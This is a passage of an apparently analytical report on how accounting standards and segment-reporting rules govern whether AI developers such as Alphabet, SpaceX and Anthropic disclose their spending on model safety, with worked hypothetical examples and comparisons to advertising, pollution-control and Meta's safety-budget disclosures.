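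ASC 350-40 lets a company capitalise only direct costs, such as pay for staff time spent on the project and outside services used for it. It excludes fees for shared cloud capacity and depreciation on servers not dedicated to the project. ASC 985-20 lets a company capitalise a share of such indirect costs.

This difference matters for AI because computing is expensive and developers move chips between jobs. Deloitte accepts usage records as a way to measure services that a project directly consumed, but not a formula that spreads a fixed fee over several projects when the company would owe the fee regardless of use. Deloitte was writing about subscriptions to AI coding tools, but its reasoning seems to apply to rented chips too.

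Suppose two developers each use $5m of computing to run the same tests for dangerous abilities on a hosted model, after capitalising has started. One pays its cloud supplier by the hour and can add the $5m to the model's cost. The other uses spare time on a cluster that it rents for a fixed fee and also uses to serve customers, so it probably has to expense the $5m at once. The two developers' testing costs would then reach the income statement in different years.

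### Training data

US GAAP has no specific guidance on data. A FASB task force once discussed the cost of acquiring content for databases but reached no consensus, so companies apply the general rules for intangible assets. They generally expense the cost of producing their own data. For licensed data, the treatment depends on whether the data has other uses and how far the model has progressed.

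| Licensed data | Hosted model (ASC 350-40) | Licensed model (ASC 985-20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For one model, before capitalising starts | Expense | Expense |
| For one model, after capitalising starts | Part of the model's cost | Generally part of the model's cost |
| With other uses | Separate asset, whose amortisation stays out of the model's cost | Separate asset, whose amortisation can enter the model's cost |
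| Only to maintain a released model | Expense | Expense |

A developer might pay $30m for a three-year licence to a collection of dangerous requests and use it to teach every new hosted model to refuse them. Because the collection has several uses, the developer records it as a separate asset and expenses $10m of it each year. If the developer's own staff wrote the requests instead, it would generally expense their pay immediately. The balance sheet might list the licensed collection under "licensed data", alongside newspaper archives and medical textbooks.

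Once a hosted model is on sale, the cost of further training can become an asset only if the training enables the model to perform additional tasks. Teaching the model a new language could qualify, but teaching it to refuse a newly discovered type of attack probably wouldn't, because that adds no new task. The developer would then expense the work as maintenance. For licensed software, the test in ASC 985-20 also covers changes that extend a product's life or make it significantly more marketable. A safety improvement that persuaded hospitals to buy a model might meet that test.

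### One training run in numbers

Suppose a training run costs $1,000m and takes all of year 1. The last $100m pays for safety tuning and testing, and the developer releases the model on the first day of year 2. If the spending never meets the conditions for capitalising, the developer records the whole $1,000m as research and development expense in year 1.

Now suppose the company meets the conditions after spending the first $400m, and all later costs are eligible. It records the remaining $600m as an asset and expects the model to last three years, so it amortises $200m a year. Kruger says companies generally put the amortisation of software they sell in cost of sales. US GAAP doesn't specify a line for hosted software, but cost of revenue is the natural place for a model that earns money from customers. Safety work makes up a sixth of the asset, so it accounts for $33.3m of each year's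 amortisation.

| $m | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| **If expensed** | | | | |
| Research and development | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety work within it | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **If capitalised after the first 400** | | | | |
| Research and development | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety work within it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of revenue | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Safety work within it | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

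In the second version, the developer did $100m of safety work in year 1, but its expenses for that year include none of it. Its expenses for the next three years include safety costs even if it dismisses the whole safety team on release day. If it had promised to devote a tenth of the run's cost to safety, it would have kept the promise, but its research expense would include no safety spending.

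The starting date changes the split:

| Capitalising starts after | Expense in year 1 | Asset | Safety work in year 1 expense | Safety work in each later year's charge |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| $400m | 400 | 600 | 0 | 33.3 |
| $900m | 900 | 100 | 0 | 33.3 |
| $950m | 950 | 50 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Never | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If capitalising starts after the company has spent $900m, when the main run has just finished, the asset consists entirely of the $100m spent on safety tuning and testing. The accounts would then show the exact cost of that work, but probably under a label such as "capitalised software", so nobody outside the company would know what the money had paid for.

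If a company trains one such model every year at the same cost, its yearly expenses eventually match its yearly spending. By year 4 it would expense $400m of the current run and $600m from the three before it. But developers' costs have been growing quickly. If each run costs twice as much as the last, the fourth costs $8,000m, including $800m of safety work. That year's expenses would include only $233m of safety costs, all from earlier runs.

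Outsiders can partly undo the effect by working out how much the company added to the asset. If there were no write-offs or sales, the additions equal the rise in the asset's balance plus the year's amortisation. The FASB considered making this easier by requiring an annual table of changes in capitalised software, and it proposed a separate line for the cash paid, but it adopted neither. ASU 2025-06 only confirms that companies must provide the same disclosures for capitalised internal-use software as for property and equipment.

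Capitalising would also affect the expense breakdowns that start in 2027. If the $600m included $60m of safety researchers' pay, that pay would not appear as employee compensation in year 1. It would reach the income statement later as part of an amortisation charge, so an outside estimate based on research pay would exclude it.

### What US developers appear to do

The published figures suggest that the largest US developers expense most of their training costs. OpenAI's research and development expense for 2025 was $19.18bn, which, according to TechSpot, probably reflects the enormous cost of training new models. TechSpot's and Zitron's reports on OpenAI's accounts do not quote a policy on software costs, so OpenAI could have capitalised a further amount.

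Anthropic's research and development expense was $9.74bn in the first half of 2026, according to a chart in the trade magazine R&D World. That is more than its compute and infrastructure line and about 57% of its operating expenses, close to OpenAI's 56% for 2025. Anthropic's capital spending in the same period was $482m, so any capitalised software in that figure equalled at most 5% of the research and development expense. The similar shares also suggest that the two companies do not differ much in how they account for training, even though they lay out their accounts differently.

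Older technology companies' published policies support the same conclusion. In its 2023 annual report, Alphabet said that its products reach technological feasibility shortly before release, and that the software costs it capitalised, including those for cloud applications, were immaterial. Microsoft also placed feasibility shortly before release in its report for that year. Both policies cover software in general and were not written for training runs that cost a billion dollars.

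### Whether models should be assets

Kruger argues that training a language model resembles coding, so companies should record the costs of training the model, checking its outputs and optimising it as an asset during the development phase. Part of Kruger's reasoning is that language models learn from code and can write it, but this has no bearing on whether the company that trained the model has created an asset. A better reason for the comparison is that coding and training both turn a design into a product that a company can sell for years.

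Capitalising also matches costs with the sales they produce. Suppose the $1,000m model earns $600m a year for three years, after running costs. If the developer expenses the whole training run, it reports a loss of $1,000m and then three annual profits of $600m. If it expenses the first $400m and capitalises the rest, spreading that $600m evenly over the three years, it reports a loss of $400m and then three annual profits of $400m. The total profit is $800m either way, but the second version gives investors a better idea of what the model earns each year after a share of its training cost is deducted.

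This benefit depends on the model lasting three years. If a rival's release made it worthless after one year, the developer would have to charge the remaining $400m in year 2, on top of the normal $200m. Its profit that year would be zero, and the smaller loss reported in year 1 would look misleading. The charge would also put all $100m of the safety work into year 2, a year after the developer did it. This is a serious objection because frontier models often have short commercial lives.

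Capitalising also gives management the same discretion over the start date as IFRS does. Expensing therefore seems better for new frontier models, and ASU 2025-06 will usually lead to it. The case for capitalising is stronger when a company adapts a proven model for a narrow task, because it knows before training what the result should do.

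## Alphabet, SpaceX and reporting by segment

Whether a developer expenses or capitalises a training run, the cost ends up in a company-wide total. Listed companies must also divide their results among their businesses, or segments. US GAAP bases this division on a company's internal reports, so a developer whose chief executive regularly receives a figure for safety spending might have to publish it.

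### The management approach

Accountants call this the management approach, because outsiders see the business divided the way its managers see it. The US rule, ASC 280, dates from 1997, and KPMG describes its aim as showing performance through the "eyes of management". Since 2009, the IASB's *IFRS 8 Operating Segments* has applied the same approach to companies that use IFRS.

Both standards depend on the chief operating decision maker, the person or group who allocates resources to segments and assesses their performance. This is a role and not a job title. The chief executive often fills it, but a group of directors can too. Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 8 Operating Segments*, part of a company is an operating segment if it meets three conditions:

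- It engages in business activities that may earn revenue and incur expenses.
- The decision maker regularly reviews its results to allocate resources and judge performance.
- Separate financial information exists for it.

A company's segments match the way its chief executive reviews results, for example by product or by country.

The company must report a segment separately if it reaches 10% on any one of three measures:

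- **Revenue:** its sales, including those to other parts of the company, compared with the combined revenue of all segments.
- **Profit or loss:** the size of its profit or loss, compared with the combined profits of the profitable segments or the combined losses of the others, whichever is larger.
- **Assets:** its assets, compared with the combined assets of all segments.

Smaller segments go into an "all other segments" category, although management can report one separately if it thinks investors would find it useful. Separately reported segments must bring in at least 75% of a company's outside revenue, so a company made up of many small businesses has to report some that miss the 10% tests.

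A company may merge segments before it applies the tests, but only if they have similar economic characteristics, such as long-term gross margins. The segments must also have similar products, production processes, customers, distribution methods and, where relevant, regulation. A company probably could not merge a chatbot for the public with a coding tool for banks, because their customers are too different.

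### Why a safety team is not normally a segment

A safety team usually fails the first condition because it has nothing to sell. Under IFRS 8, a headquarters or functional department that earns no revenue, or only incidental revenue, is not a segment. The same applies to a research department, however much it spends.

There are two possible ways around this. A segment's revenue can come from other parts of the same company, so a developer could have its product divisions pay the safety team for each test. A unit such as a start-up business can also be a segment before it earns revenue.

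Suppose the invented developer has revenue of $9,000m against its $10,000m of expenses, an operating loss of $1,000m. It decides to sell safety tests and filters to other companies, and moves all its safety work into a new division that costs $600m and has no sales yet. Its consumer business makes a profit of $400m, and its services for businesses lose $800m. The combined losses are $1,400m, so the threshold is $140m. The safety division's $600m loss is well above that, so the company would have to report the division separately if the chief executive regularly reviews its results.

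Few developers are likely to organise themselves this way. It would be awkward to put refusal training in a different division from the rest of a model's training. The division would also need a believable plan to earn more than incidental revenue.

### Significant segment expenses

For most developers, a safety figure would have to appear as an expense within a segment. In November 2023 the FASB amended ASC 280 because investors wanted more detail about segments' expenses. FASB's *ASU 2023-07* (2023) requires companies to disclose significant segment expenses in both annual and interim reports. PwC sets out three tests that such an expense must meet:

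1. It is significant to the segment.
2. The decision maker regularly receives it, or anyone could easily compute it from what the decision maker regularly receives.
3. The segment's reported profit or loss includes it.

The amendment does not list expense categories. EY's *A closer look at the FASB's new segment disclosure requirements* (2024) explains that a company discloses expenses based on the information its decision maker regularly receives. A safety expense would therefore qualify on the same terms as pay or advertising. The company would have to publish the cost of safety work if the chief executive regularly received that figure, segment profit included it and the company judged it significant.

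Segment expenses include shared costs as well as direct ones. RSM's *FASB issues final standard on segment reporting disclosures* mentions allocated corporate overhead, so a safety expense could include part of the rent on the safety team's offices.

Whatever the company does not list separately goes into "other segment items", which CPA Practice Advisor (2023) defines as segment revenue minus the significant expenses and segment profit. The company must describe in words what this remainder contains.

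The requirements also apply to a company with only one segment, according to 415 Group's *FASB issues new segment expense disclosure rules*. An AI developer that sells access to a single family of models may well run itself as a single business. Its segment would then cover the whole company, and segment profit would normally reflect all of its safety spending.

A figure published this way would be in the notes to the accounts, so an auditor would check it, unlike most of the breakdowns that SEC staff obtain from drug companies.

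### Testing the rule on $600m

Suppose the invented developer has one segment, and its chief executive receives a monthly report of expenses by function. The first column of figures below shows its segment note for the year. The second shows the same note if the monthly report also listed the cost of safety work separately, with that cost removed from the other rows to avoid counting it twice.

| Segment note, $m | Report by function only | Report includes safety |
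| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Revenue | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Safety | | 600 |
| Research and development | 5,000 | 4,650 |
| Cost of revenue | 3,500 | 3,300 |
| Sales and marketing | 900 | 900 |
| General and administrative | 600 | 550 |
| Segment loss | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Outsiders could read the exact figure in the second version and tell this developer apart from Developer B, which has the same income statement but no safety programme.

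The company would find it hard to argue that $600m of safety spending is not significant when it shows $550m of administrative costs on a separate row. It could still point out that the amendment sets no percentage threshold and that safety is only 6% of expenses. That argument would be stronger if the company listed only its two largest functions and left everything else in other segment items.

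The result depends even more on which figures the chief executive receives. The table below assumes that the company would judge any of these amounts significant.

| What the chief executive regularly receives | Safety figure the company must publish |
| --- | --- |
| Total safety spending | $600m |
| Total expenses, and safety's share of them (6%) | $600m, because it is easy to compute |
| The cost of safety research only | $350m |
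| Costs by function only | None |
| The number of safety staff and the chips they use | Probably none |
| A safety budget, without the amounts spent | Probably none |

The company does the same work at the same cost in every row. A developer could also send the full figure to its head of research every month but leave it out of the chief executive's regular report. It would then publish nothing, unless the head of research belonged to a group that acted as the decision maker.

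ASU 2023-07 doesn't define "regularly provided". EY notes that ASC 280 uses the phrase for how often the decision maker receives segment information. A line in a monthly report would clearly qualify, but a one-off answer to the chief executive's question probably would not. A yearly review of safety spending is harder to classify. According to 415 Group, if the decision maker isn't regularly given any segment expense figures, the company has to describe what expense information the decision maker uses instead, such as budgets.

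A chief executive who wanted to keep safety spending private could stop receiving the figure. The figure is useful for running the company, but updates on results and staffing might be enough for a chief executive who trusted the head of safety. Deloitte explains that a company must recast earlier periods if a change in the decision maker's reports changes which expenses are significant. The safety row would then disappear from the new note for all years, but outsiders might notice the change because the row would remain in the old filings.

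Even if a company published a figure for safety spending, it would follow management's definition of safety. Segment notes use the amounts that the decision maker sees, so "safety" could include protecting the company's own computers from hackers, or exclude the filters that screen customers' requests. Readers would need to know what each developer counted before they could compare two of them.

### The fixed list in IFRS 8

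IFRS 8 identifies segments in much the same way but has no equivalent of the significant-expense rule. For each segment, a company must disclose any amount on a fixed list that is included in segment profit or regularly provided to the decision maker. The list includes revenue, interest, depreciation and amortisation, income tax, and material non-cash items, but not research, pay or safety. If MiniMax's chief executive received a safety figure every week, the list alone would not require the company to publish it.

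One entry is more open-ended and covers material items of income and expense that the company discloses separately under IFRS 18. The IFRS Interpretations Committee considered how far this entry extends in *Disclosure of Revenues and Expenses for Reportable Segments* (2024). It concluded that a company judges materiality for its financial statements as a whole, by the size or nature of the item, and need not split every expense by segment. A developer that had already disclosed safety spending as a material item might therefore have to show which segments it belonged to, but the segment rule would not require the developer to disclose that spending in the first place.

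The committee also confirmed that a company must disclose a listed amount that forms part of segment profit, even if the decision maker never sees it separately. For example, a chief executive can't keep a segment's depreciation out of the accounts by declining to receive the figure. A fixed list therefore gives management less control over whether the items on it are disclosed, but it leaves out everything else.

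### Alphabet

Alphabet, Google's parent company, runs several very different businesses, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is the decision maker. According to Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, Pichai uses segment operating profit in annual planning and compares it with the plan during the year. The last two rows of costs below were calculated by subtraction.

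| 2025, $m | Revenue | Costs | Of which pay | Operating profit |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Google Services | 342,721 | 203,317 | 45,124 | 139,404 |
| Google Cloud | 58,705 | 44,795 | 22,078 | 13,910 |
| Other Bets | 1,537 | 9,052 | not shown | −7,515 |
| Alphabet-level activities | −127 | 16,633 | not shown | −16,760 |
| Total | 402,836 | 273,797 | | 129,039 |

Google Services includes Search and YouTube, and Google Cloud sells computing and software to businesses. Other Bets combines several smaller segments. The −127 in the revenue column is a loss on currency hedging.

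Google Cloud had about 15% of the segments' combined revenue, which meets the revenue test, so Alphabet must report it separately. Its profit was only 9% of the combined profits of the two profitable segments, but a segment needs to meet only one of the size tests. Other Bets meets neither the revenue test nor the profit test.

Alphabet-level activities cost more than Other Bets but are not a segment. They cover three main kinds of cost:

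- shared AI research and development, including the pay and computing used to develop Alphabet's general AI models
- company-wide initiatives such as philanthropy
- shared corporate costs, such as finance, legal work and certain fines

The category was formerly called "Corporate Costs, Unallocated", according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*. The change of name fits what the category now contains. Alphabet says in its annual report that it has centralised development of the frontier models that serve its businesses. The category's $5,894m loss in the last quarter of 2025 primarily reflected shared AI research and development, according to a note reproduced in James Sharp's *Alphabet announces Q4 fiscal year 2025 results*. If "primarily" means more than half, Alphabet spent at least $2.9bn on that research and development in the quarter.

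Testing a new Gemini model for dangerous abilities would probably be among these shared costs, because it is part of developing a general model. The $16.6bn cost of Alphabet-level activities is therefore the closest figure to Alphabet's spending on frontier model safety. It is an upper limit on the safety work included in that category, but it is far too high to be useful, and the lower limit is still zero.

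Other safety costs belong to the segments. Filters that run when a business uses Gemini through Google Cloud presumably add to that segment's computing costs, which Alphabet allocates mostly by usage, headcount or revenue. Alphabet's accounting policies include content reviewers' pay in cost of revenue, and the pay of YouTube video reviewers would be part of the $45.1bn of pay at Google Services. The $9.1bn of costs at Other Bets, which includes Waymo, include the safety testing of self-driving cars.

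Because Alphabet reports spending on general model development outside its segments, the significant-expense rule does not apply to that spending. Suppose Pichai received a monthly report showing $800m of safety research on Gemini. The amount would meet the second test but fail the third, since no segment's profit includes it, so Alphabet would not have to publish it under this rule, however large it was.

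Alphabet has an ordinary business reason for this arrangement, since the same models support Search, YouTube and Google Cloud, and any split of their development cost would be partly arbitrary. Leaving the cost out of segment results also makes it easier to judge how well each segment's managers perform. But the accounts therefore give less detail about Alphabet's frontier research than about its older businesses. Outsiders can see how much of the cost of Google Services and Google Cloud is pay, but they see only one net figure for Alphabet-level activities.

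### SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026, and its prospectus treats AI as a segment. Tunguz, in *SpaceX S-1 Analysis*, gives the main figures for each segment:

| 2025, $bn | Revenue | Operating margin | Capital spending |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Starlink | 11.4 | 39% | 4.2 |
| Space | 4.1 | −16% | 3.8 |
| AI | 3.2 | −199% | 12.7 |

The AI segment had revenue of $3.2bn and an operating margin of −199%, so its operating loss was $6.4bn, which matches the figure in Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Its expenses were therefore about $9.6bn. This is the closest figure to safety spending in the coverage of the filing, and it shows only that the AI business spent between zero and $9.6bn on safety.

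The segment includes advertising and subscriptions on the social network X, as well as xAI's computing infrastructure and its chatbot, Grok. A safety budget for the segment could cover both testing Grok for dangerous abilities and removing threats posted by X's users. Even if AI and social media were reported separately, it would be unclear where some costs belonged, because Grok operates within X.

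SpaceX files under US GAAP, so its segment note must also show any significant expense figures that its decision maker regularly receives. Musk is most likely that person, because SpaceX's *DRS*, a draft of the prospectus, lists him as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Unlike Alphabet, SpaceX appears to include model development in a segment's results. If Musk regularly received a significant figure for safety work on Grok, SpaceX would therefore have to publish it.

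The size of the segment's loss depends heavily on the measure of profit used. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that the AI arm lost $1.2bn, apparently on SpaceX's adjusted measure. Such measures usually exclude depreciation and share awards, which would explain much of the $5.2bn difference from the operating loss. The choice of measure affects the third test, because the rule covers only expenses included in the reported segment profit. If SpaceX's segment measure excludes depreciation, it would leave out most of the cost of safety experiments on the company's own chips but still include the researchers' salaries.

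Depreciation is likely to grow quickly. The AI business accounted for $7.72bn of SpaceX's $10.1bn of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar. It lost $2.5bn in the same quarter, well above its average quarterly loss in 2025.

The results of SpaceX's AI segment will also depend on a competitor's work. If SpaceX records Anthropic's computing payments of $1.25bn a month in the segment, they will add $15bn a year to its revenue, nearly five times the 2025 total. Anthropic may use some of this computing for safety experiments. The cost of electricity for those experiments would then be an AI expense at SpaceX, although SpaceX's own safety team had no part in them.

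### Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) announced that its share offering closed on 20 November, so it now has public shareholders. ASC 280 applies to both its prospectus and its annual reports. Rijo and Sacra concentrate on company-wide figures, which suggests that Anthropic has a single segment. That would fit a business built around one family of models.

If Anthropic has one segment, its segment note must list the significant expenses that its decision maker regularly receives. These would most likely be the main lines of its income statement. Sacra reports expenses of $18.8bn for compute and infrastructure and about $4.9bn for personnel in the first nine months of 2026. These would be the closest figures to safety spending.

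Anthropic would struggle to call a sizeable safety budget insignificant. Its operating expenses for the nine months were about $34.5bn. If it spent 6% of that on safety, the same share as the invented developer, that would be about $2.1bn, slightly more than the donation-matching charges it singled out in the third quarter.

The absence of a safety row would therefore imply either that the decision maker does not regularly receive a cost for safety work or that the company considers the amount too small to matter to the segment. Neither would prove that Anthropic spends little on safety. Its leaders may track safety by test results, the number of researchers or the share of chips that each team uses. They may also consider safety too much a part of building models for a separate cost to mean much.

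Other people inside the company could receive the figure without triggering disclosure. The Anthropic prospectus describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can generally elect a majority of the board. The trust could ask for a quarterly report on safety spending. Its trustees do not allocate resources within the business, so they would not be the decision maker under ASC 280. The report would stay private as long as the decision maker did not regularly receive it too.

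### The case for the approach, and against it

The management approach costs companies little, because they publish figures they already produce. Companies complained that their systems do not record the data needed for the expense breakdowns due in 2027. That objection would not apply to a safety figure that a company's chief executive already receives every month.

Segment reporting also shows investors how management thinks about the business. SpaceX treats AI as one segment, which shows that its leaders review a social network and a model developer together. Reporting this way should also make it harder for a company to describe its business differently in presentations and financial statements. Deloitte's *5.11 Segments* explains that a company's segments should be consistent with how it describes itself in its annual report, earnings releases and website.

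FASB chair Richard Jones called the 2023 proposal the "single largest improvement to segment reporting" in more than two decades, 415 Group reports. It is an improvement for readers interested in safety, because the earlier rules did not require a company to publish an expense just because its chief executive watched it. Companies also can't withhold a required figure on the grounds that it would help competitors. The IASB considered an exemption for competitive harm but left it out of IFRS 8, and ASC 280 has none either.

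The main criticism is that companies can control what they disclose by choosing what goes into their internal reports. KPMG says SEC staff have worried for several years that companies report too few segments and leave out required information about the ones they report. Auditors and the SEC can challenge a company that hides a figure its chief executive receives, but have much less basis for objecting if the chief executive never asked for the figure.

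The results are also hard to compare. Alphabet's $16.6bn includes legal costs and philanthropy but leaves out the cost of serving customers. SpaceX's $9.6bn includes a social network and probably the cost of running Grok for its users. Readers can't tell from these figures which company spent more on developing models, let alone on making them safe. The FASB disliked internal breakdowns for the 2027 rule partly because they are hard to compare, but accepted them for segment reporting, which aims to show management's view.

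Comparability between companies matters less to someone following one developer over time. A safety row based on the chief executive's reports would show whether spending rose or fell under management's own definition. For this purpose, the approach is better than a fixed list that omits safety.

The segment reporting rule also gives regulators an indirect way to obtain a figure for safety spending. Suppose a law required each large developer's chief executive to review the cost of safety work every quarter. Under existing accounting standards, a US developer that included the cost in segment profit and judged it significant would then have to publish it. However, the law would have little effect on what Alphabet reports about its frontier research as long as Alphabet kept that research outside its segments.

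## Spending by purpose that companies do report: advertising, pollution control and Meta's safety budget

Under the US segment rule, a developer has to publish a safety figure only if its chief executive regularly receives one. Companies must report some other costs whether or not their managers receive the figures, including a few that rule-makers define by the purpose of the spending. One is research and development, which covers work aimed at new or better products. Advertising and pollution control are narrower categories and probably closer to safety in size. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has also announced totals for "safety and security" that no accounting rule required.

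### Advertising

US GAAP defines advertising by its purpose, as the promotion of a company, brand or product to improve the company's image or make people want to buy. The definition goes back to 1993, when the US accountants' professional body issued a statement mainly about when to expense advertising costs. The current rule, ASC 720-35, requires companies to disclose total advertising expense in the notes for every period in the income statement, as PwC sets out.

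The company must also disclose whether it expenses advertising costs as it incurs them or when the advertisement first runs. If a company films a $10m commercial in December and first broadcasts it in January, the $10m falls in a different year under each policy. A reader who knows the policy can allow for this.

Meta's accounts show how much information the note adds. The figures up to 2019 come from Facebook's 2019 *Form 10-K*, the annual report that US companies file with the SEC, and the later figures come from Meta's 2024 annual report.

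| $m | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Marketing and sales | 4,725 | 7,846 | 9,876 | 15,262 | 12,301 | 11,347 |
| Advertising within it | 324 | 1,100 | 1,570 | 2,650 | 2,020 | 2,060 |
| Advertising's share | 7% | 14% | 16% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

Marketing and sales expense rose by $3.1bn in 2018, and readers can calculate from the note that advertising accounted for about $0.8bn of the rise. Advertising stayed below a fifth of marketing and sales expense throughout these years. In 2017 it was only 1.6% of Facebook's total costs, compared with 6% for safety at the invented developer. Spending on a particular purpose can therefore have its own audited figure even when it is a small share of total costs.

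Advertising is easier to count than safety because companies buy most of it from outsiders, and the invoices show what they bought. Some spending is still hard to classify. A company that sponsors a football team, for example, may want publicity, goodwill with local politicians and good seats for its clients. Accountants have kept advertising as a category for three decades despite such cases.

### Pollution control

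The SEC's Regulation S-K governs the parts of a filing outside the financial statements. Under Item 101, a company describing its business must disclose the material effects of complying with government regulations. These include estimated capital spending on "environmental control facilities" for the current year and any later period where it is material.

In 1971 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the SEC for much broader environmental disclosure, relying on a 1969 law that required federal agencies to consider the environment. The SEC found little investor demand for most of what the group wanted, but in 1976 it required companies to disclose estimated capital spending on pollution control. In 1979 an appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to go further. No similar federal law requires the SEC to consider AI.

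Item 101 does not define the category, so companies must decide what counts. ExxonMobil, for example, has used definitions from the American Petroleum Institute, its industry's trade body. The company put its worldwide environmental spending for 2019 at about $5bn, mostly expenses and the rest capital spending. This figure covers far more than the facilities the SEC asks about, and it appears in management's discussion, outside the audited statements.

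The rule already applies to AI developers that fit pollution controls to gas turbines at a data centre. If the cost is material, they have to disclose an estimate. Since 2020 the wider part of Item 101 has covered all government regulation, not only environmental rules. If a law required developers to run costly safety tests, listed developers would therefore have to describe any material effect on their capital spending and earnings. But they could do much of this without giving figures, and the requirement would not cover voluntary safety work.

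The EU Taxonomy, a 2020 law, defines in much more detail which economic activities count as environmentally sustainable. An activity qualifies if it contributes substantially to one of six environmental objectives, does no significant harm to the other five, respects minimum social safeguards and meets technical criteria. Large companies within the law's scope report what share of their revenue, capital spending and operating spending relates to qualifying activities.

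If a European developer spends €2,000m on buildings and equipment in a year, including €500m on a data centre that meets the energy-efficiency criteria, then 25% of its capital spending meets the criteria. The equivalent share of operating spending is harder to interpret because, under the law, the total includes only certain costs, such as repairs, short leases and research that the company has not capitalised, and excludes the electricity to run the chips.

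Ørsted, the Danish offshore wind company, has reported that about 99% of its capital spending qualifies. Companies publish these shares in the management report, again outside the audited financial statements, and if auditors check them, they usually apply a lower standard than in a full audit. The category also took a lot of work to build. The European Commission proposed the law in 2018, and companies first reported how much of their activity met the criteria in 2023. In 2025, after companies complained about the burden, the Commission simplified the rules so that they no longer have to assess activities making up less than a tenth of the total.

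### Meta's announced totals

Meta's totals are the closest thing to a published safety budget at a large technology company. They mostly cover removing terrorist propaganda, child exploitation and hate speech from social networks, and blocking fake accounts and covert influence campaigns. Meta was called Facebook until October 2021.

| When | Announced spending on safety and security | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
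| November 2019 | "Billions of dollars a year" | More than 35,000 |
| September 2021 | More than $13bn since 2016 | 40,000 |
| October 2021 | On track for more than $5bn in 2021 | More than 40,000 |
| Later, from a 2023 company report | $20bn since 2016 | Around 40,000 |
| October 2024 | More than $50bn since 2016 | 40,000 |

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave the 2019 figure on a press call that Facebook (2019) transcribed. He added that the budget was larger than the company's whole revenue when it went public. Facebook went public in May 2012, after revenue of $3.7bn in 2011, so the remark implies a budget of more than $3.7bn.

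The $13bn total is from Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021), which it published while under heavy criticism for the harm its services caused. A month later Zuckerberg gave analysts the $5bn figure and said he believed it was more than any other technology company spent, even adjusted for size (ITWeb). Outsiders could not check this because the other companies had no comparable figure to publish.

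The first three statements are roughly consistent. If spending in 2020 at least matched the $3.7bn for 2019, and about $3.6bn of the 2021 money had been spent by late September, the total for that period is about $11bn or more. That leaves about $2bn or less of the $13bn for 2017 and 2018 combined, which is plausible if the work expanded quickly around 2019. However, this calculation compares a budget with money "invested", and the two may not measure the same thing.

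Meta's later spending is harder to work out because the end date of its $20bn total is unclear. The total appears on a page about elections, where Meta cites its 2023 report on responsible business practices. If the total runs to the end of 2022, Meta spent about $5.6bn in 2022, slightly more than the year before. If it runs to the end of 2023, the $5.6bn covers two years, and annual spending roughly halved.

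In October 2024, Meta's head of public policy for Canada put the total since 2016 at more than $50bn (openparliament.ca (2024)). If the figure of $20bn by the end of 2022 was right, Meta spent the other $30bn in under two years, or about $16bn a year. That is three times the 2021 rate and more than Meta's marketing and sales expense in 2023. The speaker may have misspoken, or Meta may have changed what it counts.

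Readers can't use Meta's accounts to choose between the $20bn and $50bn figures, just as they couldn't with Developers A and B. The company's costs totalled $369bn over six of the eight years from 2017 to 2024 (excluding 2020 and 2021), and either figure would fit easily within that.

### Which lines carried the cost

Facebook's annual report for 2019 lists "professional services such as content reviewers" under marketing and sales, alongside promotional spending and the pay of sales staff. The company therefore recorded at least some of the cost of people who screen posts for violence and abuse on the same line as its advertising costs. It also told investors that it would increase spending on community and product operations in 2020 to support its security efforts.

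Other safety costs fell under different expense lines. On the 2019 press call, Monika Bickert, who led the policy team, described three groups: the policy team writes the rules, engineers build the detection systems, and reviewers apply the rules to particular posts. The annual report does not assign each group's costs to an expense line, but its descriptions of the four lines suggest the following.

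| Safety work | Likely expense line | Line total in 2019, $m |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| Running detection systems in data centres | Cost of revenue | 12,770 |
| Engineers who build those systems | Research and development | 13,600 |
| Outside content reviewers | Marketing and sales | 9,876 |
| Staff who write the content rules | General and administrative | 10,465 |

Because Alphabet puts reviewers' pay in cost of revenue, the same kind of work lowers its gross margin but leaves Facebook's untouched.

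The accounts give an upper limit on the cost of the reviewers in 2019, but no useful lower limit. Marketing and sales expense was $9,876m. This included $1,570m of advertising, which companies must disclose and which had nothing to do with safety, and $569m of share awards, which outside reviewers presumably did not receive. Subtracting both leaves $7,737m, most of which must have been spent on other things, such as promotions and the pay of sales and marketing staff. This limit is still more than double any likely cost of the reviewers.

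The $5bn for 2021 is no easier to reconstruct from the accounts. Marketing and sales was $14.0bn that year, research and development $24.7bn and cost of revenue $22.6bn, according to the filing database edgar.tools. Safety and security would be 36% of marketing and sales or 8% of all three together, and the accounts don't show how to divide it among them. Headcount doesn't help much either. Spread over 40,000 people, $5bn is $125,000 each, which also has to pay for technology. Wagner (2021) reports in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* that the 40,000 include outside contractors who moderate content. These contractors probably cost much less than engineers, but Facebook did not publish how many of each there were.

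This spending has since become harder to trace. By 2024 Meta described the same item as "professional services to support our community and product operations", without the words "content reviewers". Marketing and sales expenses fell by 8% that year. Meta attributed the fall mainly to lower restructuring charges and partly to lower staff pay, so a reader can't tell whether it spent less on reviewing.

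One exact safety-related figure from these years is the $5.0bn charge Facebook recorded in 2019 to settle with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, over its handling of users' privacy. In explaining its results, the company gave the settlement its own row within general and administrative expenses, because readers could not otherwise have understood why those expenses tripled in a year.

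### What makes a purpose comparable

| Category | Who defined it | What it counts | In audited statements? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
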